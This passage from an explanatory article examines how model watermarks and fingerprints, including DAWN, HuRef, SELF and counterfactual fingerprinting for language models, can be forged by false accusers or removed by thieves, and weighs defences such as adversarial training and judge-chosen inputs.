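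The judge accepts a claim if the model gives at least two of the ten answers. Unmarked models gave a required answer less than once in 1,000 tries, so an innocent model should pass about 4.5 times in 100,000:

$$1-(0.999)^{10}-10\,(0.001)(0.999)^{9}\approx 4.5\times10^{-5}.$$

This is reassuring for a single claim, but a claimant who tried lists in private could expect one to succeed after only about 22,000 tries. Russinovich and colleagues say that forgery is infeasible without fine-tuning the model, and give a much smaller probability of 1 in 256<sup>10</sup>. That is the chance of guessing all ten answers, but the judge requires only two correct answers. If the judge required five, the chance would fall to about 2.5 in 10<sup>13</sup>, and a freshly marked model that gives each answer 90% of the time would still pass more than 99.9% of the time. However, heavy fine-tuning weakens the mark,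 so more thieves would escape if the judge required five.

The hash must also cover the exact input. DAWN computes its wrong labels with a keyed hash but deliberately ignores small changes to an image, so that a thief can't spot the wrong answers by sending two nearly identical queries. Liu and colleagues' accuser could therefore let the key determine a label and then alter the image. The label stayed valid for more than 88% of the altered images.

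#### Inputs chosen by the judge

For an ordinary trigger set, the judge could also write the list and give each developer one to train into the model. Liu and colleagues note that every developer would then have to deal with the judge before releasing a model, even though few models ever lead to a dispute. The judge would also hold the secret of every mark, so a single leak could help thieves remove all of them.

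Fingerprints suit this approach better because the judge can compute them from a finished model. The developer registers only the model, and the judge prepares the list if a dispute arises. This doesn't work for DAWN, whose trigger inputs come from customers, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training data in advance. DAWN's customers could sign their queries to stop the accuser from altering them later, but the accuser could collude with a customer.

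### Making innocent models harder to accuse

Developers can defend themselves with adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that this cut the false claim's match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered images from 86.3% to 83.1%. Adversarial training also takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

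Even then, the defence isn't complete. The average threshold for the abstract-image scheme on CIFAR-10 was 29.0%, so a developer whose innocent model matches 32.5% of the list would still lose the case. An accuser can also make larger alterations than the developer trained for, although a judge may notice them. The defence is also unfair to honest developers, who would all have to accept a worse model in case somebody accuses them.

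### Forged claims against language models

Language models give an accuser more ways to produce a false match, because anybody can write a prompt and there are many ways to compare two answers. Zhang and colleagues examined HuRef, a fingerprint that combines a language model's weights with chosen input tokens. They found that an accuser could choose the tokens so that unrelated models looked similar. Their own method, SELF, uses no inputs and instead compares the singular values of $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and the eigenvalues of $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, numbers that describe how strongly these matrices stretch space in different directions. These numbers are invariants, like those behind the Lenovo team's watermark.

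This leaves an accuser no inputs to manipulate, but the judge needs the weights of both models. Like the comparison of Pangu and Qwen, it can't show which model came first.

The problem of transfer arises again when the judge can only send prompts. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes adding text to multiple-choice questions so that the owner's model switches to an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give. Models derived from the owner's model tend to switch too. In tests on four families of language models, a derived model scored higher than an independent one about 98.6% of the time.

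The method assumes an honest owner. Wu and colleagues found that very strong alterations also affect independent models more, so they stop before that point, but a false accuser would want to go past it. The judge could measure the strength of each alteration on the accuser's registered model and reject extreme ones. However, an accuser might get the same effect with moderate alterations by preparing them on several models at once, as Liu and colleagues did with images, so the judge would still have to test the prompts on independent models.

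*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) concedes that someone could use its method to mark a model they don't own and then claim it. It argues that such a claim would fail without other evidence, such as records of the training data, computing logs or electricity bills.

Training records are harder to produce than a list of prompts, but people can forge them too. In proof-of-learning, the claimant saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, and the judge repeats the training steps to check that each version leads to the next. Liu and colleagues report that other researchers have produced valid-looking records with less computation than the original training took. The scheme also works only if the disputed model is identical to the one in the records, so a thief can defeat it with a little fine-tuning.
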